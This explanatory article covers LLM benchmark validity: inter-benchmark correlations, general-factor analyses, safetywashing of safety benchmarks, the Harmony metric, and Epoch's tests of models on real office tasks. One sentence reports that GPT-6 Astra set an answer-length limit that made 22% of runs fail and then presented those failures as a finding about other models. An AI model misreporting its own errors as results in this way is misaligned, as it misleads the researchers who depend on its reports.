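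A test's format can affect how models rank as much as its subject does. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool that finds test items relevant to a described use, such as "organic chemistry", among about 70,000 items from existing benchmarks. In the results for Hinduism, the models that did best on items from a multiple-choice test ranked almost last on items from HellaSwag, where a model has to complete a passage. Both sets of items concern the same religion, so a weak correlation between them would be poor evidence that they measure two kinds of religious knowledge.

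### MathVista and the questions that weren't mathematics

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues give a real example of the fourth step. They used the results of 37 models on a public leaderboard to compare four benchmarks of mathematical questions about images (MathVista, MathVision, MathVerse and DynaMath). The correlations were weaker than one might expect from tests of the same subject, and MathVista had the lowest correlations.

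MathVista may have correlated weakly with the other three benchmarks because between 30% and 40% of its questions asked about scientific figures, charts, tables or ordinary photographs rather than standard mathematics. When the researchers removed the general questions about images, the correlation rose considerably. It rose further when they also removed questions from CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, although MathVista had labelled those questions as mathematical.

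The increase is more convincing because shortening a test normally lowers its correlations with other tests. If a benchmark has a reliability of 0.9, removing a random 35% of its items lowers the reliability to 0.85 and the correlations by about 3%. The removed questions must therefore have been making MathVista's ranking differ more from those of the other tests.

The questions that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues call "noise" may be noise only to someone who wants to measure mathematics. Reading charts is a useful skill, and MathVista may have measured it reliably. The researchers didn't report a split-half check, which would have shown how much of the original disagreement was random.

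Removing questions also risks circular reasoning. If a developer keeps removing them until a benchmark agrees with related benchmarks, the agreement is just a result of the selection. Removing whole categories according to existing labels limits this risk, but overruling a label, as with the CLEVR questions, takes more judgement. A developer would do better to decide which questions are irrelevant before looking at the correlations.

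The researchers conclude that a benchmark meant to represent a whole field should overlap a lot with others in that field, while a specialized one should overlap less. This is a reasonable guide for choosing between sound benchmarks, but it can't show that a benchmark is sound. A poor test of mathematics and a good test of an unusual mathematical skill could have the same low correlation with other mathematics benchmarks.

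### From human intelligence tests to a general factor in AI

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others because of a single underlying ability, a general factor he called *g*. Researchers have used factor analysis, which explains the correlations among many tests by a few unobserved variables, to look for a similar factor in language models.

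In an early study of this kind, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell and colleagues analyzed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. Ilić and Gignac then found one dominant factor among 591 models on 12 benchmarks, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the average correlation between tests was 0.56 in the first study and 0.73 in the second.

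Ilić and Gignac's factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% for the general factor in human intelligence tests. Part of this gap may arise because human scores are less reliable, rather than because AI models' abilities are more unified. Ilić and Gignac point out that people get tired and lose concentration over a long series of tests, which lowers the correlations between their scores. They named the factor "artificial general ability" rather than artificial general intelligence, which they would expect to show up in tests of spatial as well as verbal ability.

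The number of factors a study finds depends partly on which tests it includes. The *ADELE technical blog*, which describes a method for rating what test items demand of a model, argues that finding the structure of ability requires a broad enough set of tests. It attributes the conflict between findings of three factors and findings of one partly to studies that used too narrow a set.

Individual correlations can also look more informative than they are. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports positive correlations among all the benchmarks it compares, but the correlation between HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and MMLU-Pro is only 0.04. The paper interprets this as evidence that coding and difficult general knowledge are nearly independent. But it required each pair of benchmarks to share only five models. If this pair had just five, the 95% confidence interval would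 run from about −0.87 to +0.89, which includes strong correlations in either direction.

### General capability and "Claudiness"

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham of the research group Epoch AI examined the variation in benchmark scores that remains after the general factor. He used data from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. He kept benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores, and filled in each missing score from the five most similar cases. He then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that capture the most variation.

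The first component captured about half the variance. Its main weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. It therefore works as a measure of general capability.

The second component was only slightly larger than random data would produce. It had positive weights on tests in which a model acts as an agent, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35), and negative weights on a video test (−0.35) and the hardest FrontierMath problems (−0.26). Burnham first described it as "good at agentic tasks, but bad at vision… and also bad at math", and a colleague recognized this as the profile of Claude models. The five models that scored highest on this component were all Claude models from Anthropic, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

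Burnham thinks this matches Anthropic's known focus on agentic coding. The pattern could also come partly from the filled-in scores. If a model's missing scores are filled in mostly from other models by the same developer, that developer's models will look more alike than they are. This component is close to the noise level, so it needs a check on complete data before anyone relies on it.

Later results do show differences between developers by subject. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports an overall index value of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Astra scored 164 and Fable 167. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics. The overall score is therefore a poor basis for choosing between these two models for programming.

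### What could produce a general factor

The simplest explanation is that models have one broad ability, and that improving it helps with every task. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* comes close to this view. In its analysis of 156 models, all ten benchmarks had high loadings (above 0.76) on a single factor, and the paper concludes that many benchmarks measure the same underlying construct.

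Burnham calls this kind of world "deep" and contrasts it with a "contingent" one, where models have many unrelated abilities that developers have to work on separately. But customers want models that are good at everything, so developers improve all the abilities at once. Larger training runs and shared training data would have a similar effect. A newer, larger model would usually beat an older, smaller one on every benchmark, and the scores would show a strong general factor even though no single ability caused it.

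Burnham acknowledges that benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. He considers Claudiness weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. He sees stronger evidence in how much developers spend on specialized training data, though they might buy such data even if training on one task also helped with others.

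A third explanation is that the benchmarks are too similar. Many use the same question formats, and some are versions of one another. Zeng and Papailiopoulos merged different versions of the same benchmark before analyzing their score matrix, because otherwise the matrix's simple structure might reflect repeated measurement rather than shared capability. Burnham suspects that publicity also has an effect, because benchmarks on which the top models do badly tend to get more attention.

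Comparing models of similar size and age can help separate these explanations. If scores on two benchmarks still correlate among such models after correction for noise, general progress over time can't be the whole cause. But some of the models may have better training data, which could raise their scores on both benchmarks.

A developer could get better evidence by training one model further on programming only, then testing it on mathematics, law and image questions. Gains on all of them would support a broad ability, while gains in programming alone would support separate skills. Burnham suggests the cheaper test of finding an unusual benchmark that models can't have trained for and checking whether scores on it correlate with general capability. But outsiders rarely know what is in a model's training data, so they can't easily tell which benchmarks are unusual for it.

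### Safety benchmarks that track capability

If a safety benchmark measures nothing separate from general capability, its score rises as models become more capable, and a developer can present that rise as progress on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) named this practice and tested how many safety benchmarks would allow it.

They first gave each model a capabilities score, using the first principal component of scores on 12 benchmarks such as MMLU, MATH and HellaSwag. For 26 chat models, this component accounted for 70.8% of the variance. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the capabilities score and the score on each safety benchmark, after adjusting the safety scores so that higher always meant safer. They also correlated the safety scores with training compute, which they could obtain or estimate for 21 of the 26 models.

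| Benchmark | What it is meant to test | Correlation with capabilities | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | supervision of models on long texts | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| ETHICS | recognizing moral considerations | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common falsehoods | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | giving answers people prefer | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Discrim-Eval | discrimination in decisions | 0.33 | 0.34 |
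| CrowS-Pairs | social stereotypes | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | social stereotypes | −0.37 | −0.18 |
| MACHIAVELLI | harmful behaviour in text games | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Sycophancy | repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 | −0.67 |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. By that standard, the first four safety benchmarks look much like additional capability benchmarks. Ren and colleagues conclude that a benchmark highly correlated with capabilities is unsuitable for measuring distinct safety progress, and they recommend that developers of new safety benchmarks report this correlation.

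The choice of formula alone can determine whether a calibration score tracks accuracy. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and Ren and colleagues tested two measures of it on chat models answering MMLU questions. The Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while root-mean-square calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so it also depends on how often the model is right. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, and another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but on yes-or-no questions their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09, where lower is better.

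A high correlation with capability doesn't prove that a benchmark measures only capability. Developers may give their most capable models the most safety training, and both scores would then rise together for separate reasons. The similar correlations with training compute don't rule this out, because developers probably also give their largest models the most attention in other ways.

Low correlations are also hard to interpret. Ren and colleagues treat values below 0.40 as low, but with 26 models the 95% interval around Discrim-Eval's 0.33 runs from about −0.06 to 0.64. They also didn't correct for reliability, so a safety benchmark could appear distinct from capability just because it is very noisy. Noise is a particular concern for MACHIAVELLI, because they found that its scores varied little between models. They do warn that readers can infer little about a benchmark's quality from a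 low correlation.

Sycophancy scores have a strong negative correlation with capability (−0.67), although Ren and colleagues group this result with the low correlations. The benchmark is hard to use for safetywashing because more capable models repeated users' opinions more, so a developer couldn't raise this safety score just by building a more capable model.

Desai and colleagues' later results partly agree with this. In their study, BBQ's accuracy score correlated with scores on reasoning benchmarks, and Ren and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.77 between capabilities and BBQ's unambiguous questions. But if most safety benchmarks reliably measured general capability, they should also correlate strongly with one another, and in Desai and colleagues' study they often didn't. Some must therefore measure other things or be noisy.

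### Even performance across a benchmark's parts

The correlations above compare whole benchmarks, but a model can get a good score on a single benchmark by doing well on its largest topic and badly on the others. *The Flaw of Averages* proposes a measure called Harmony to detect this. Harmony is meant to be high when a model performs about equally well on all parts of a benchmark and no part dominates the total.

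The method first sorts the items into between 2 and 20 groups, putting together items for which the model gives similar probabilities to possible answers. It then compares the model's accuracy on each group, *aᵢ*, with its overall accuracy, *μ*:

*Kᵢ* = *e*^(−((*aᵢ* − *μ*) / *b*)²)

*pᵢ* = *wᵢKᵢ* / Σ *wⱼKⱼ*

Harmony = −(Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*) / ln *k*

*wᵢ* is group *i*'s share of the items, and *k* is the number of groups. *b* is 1.48 times the median distance of the accuracies from their median, or two percentage points, whichever is larger. The last line is the entropy of the *p* values, divided by its maximum so that it lies between 0 and 1.

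A few invented cases show how the formula behaves.

| Sizes of the groups | Accuracy on each group | Harmony |
|---|---|---|
| three equal groups | 70%, 70%, 70% | 1.00 |
| three equal groups | 68%, 70%, 72% | 0.98 |
| three equal groups | 50%, 70%, 90% | 0.98 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% of items | 70%, 70%, 70% | 0.58 |
| four equal groups | 30%, 70%, 72%, 74% | 0.05 |

Harmony clearly detects the single weak subject in the last row. But it can't distinguish a range of 4 points from one of 40, because *b* grows with the differences it is supposed to measure. With two groups of equal size, Harmony is always 1, since both accuracies are equally far from the mean. A model that gets 90% on microbiology and 50% on plant biology would therefore get a perfect value, even though *The Flaw of Averages* uses those figures as an example of a misleading average. In the fourth row, the low value comes entirely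 from the sizes of the groups, because the model does equally well on all three.

The researchers calculated Harmony for 36 models from five families on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. They prefer benchmarks where Harmony is high on average and varies little between models. ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, did poorly because questions about biology outnumber those about physics, chemistry and geography. A model that is good at biology could therefore appear to be good at science in general.

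They also removed items that were too similar to others. This changed accuracy significantly on benchmarks with low Harmony but not on those with high Harmony. But they removed up to half of the items from the least harmonious benchmarks and as little as 5% from the most harmonious, which favours that result. Removing the same share from every benchmark would have been a fairer test.

Larger models did not always perform more evenly. Harmony tended to rise with size in the Gemma and OLMo families but to fall in the Qwen and Llama families, so a higher average score doesn't guarantee broader abilities. Given the problems with the formula, a table showing the accuracy and number of items for each subject would be easier to interpret than Harmony alone.

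### High index values and real work

A general factor calculated from benchmarks may describe performance on benchmarks better than performance on other work. Epoch AI has compared the two by giving models tasks from its own office. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) list six models and 11 tasks for the October 2026 round. The tasks range from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. People graded the output against the requirements they would apply to an employee's work, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch was willing to automate the task.

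Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average, at 65%. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on tasks that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

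The graders rated these two models close to each other, broadly in line with the index. But a high index value did not mean that a model could do the work. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or revised the results if an employee had submitted them. They also point out that a model may score 65% by meeting the easier requirements, so that score doesn't mean it is 65% of the way to automating a task. In November, Hong (2026) reported on two newer models and four others in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six met the employee standard, including the two at the top of the index.

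Two models with the same index value could also perform quite differently at work, even if the index were a good predictor overall. Suppose the index and the work scores correlated at 0.9 across models, and the work scores had a standard deviation of 20 points. In about one in ten pairs of models with the same index value, the work scores would still differ by 20 points or more.

The tie between Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on the graded work is uncertain too. If the difference between the two models has a standard deviation of 20 points from task to task, their average difference over 11 tasks has a 95% margin of error of about 13 points. The tasks come from one research organization, so a law firm or a hospital might get different results. Still, someone deciding whether to give a model research work should put more weight on graded tasks like these than on the model's index value.

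### What correlations can show about breadth

A narrow benchmark can predict broad performance. In Smola's tests on nine pooled leaderboards, the astronomy subject of MMLU was usually the best first choice for predicting other scores. It predicts them because models that knew more astronomy also tended to be better at other things. But a developer could raise the astronomy score by training a model on a few astronomy textbooks, without changing the model's other abilities.

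Correlations also don't reflect how well models perform in absolute terms. If every model scored exactly 30 points lower on programming in Go than in Python, the scores would correlate perfectly. An analyst might then drop the Go test as redundant and never notice that all the models were much worse at Go. This mistake is easy to make with existing benchmarks, where Diddee and colleagues found far fewer items for programming in Go than in Python.

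Anyone claiming that a model is broadly capable therefore needs to list what the tests cover and report the model's performance on each part. Correlations can support the claim if they hold across different question formats and among models of similar size and age. They can also suggest that a benchmark measures a distinct skill, if the benchmark is highly reliable but the general factor explains little of its variance. Someone still has to read the questions to find out whether that skill is the intended one, as the MathVista case shows.
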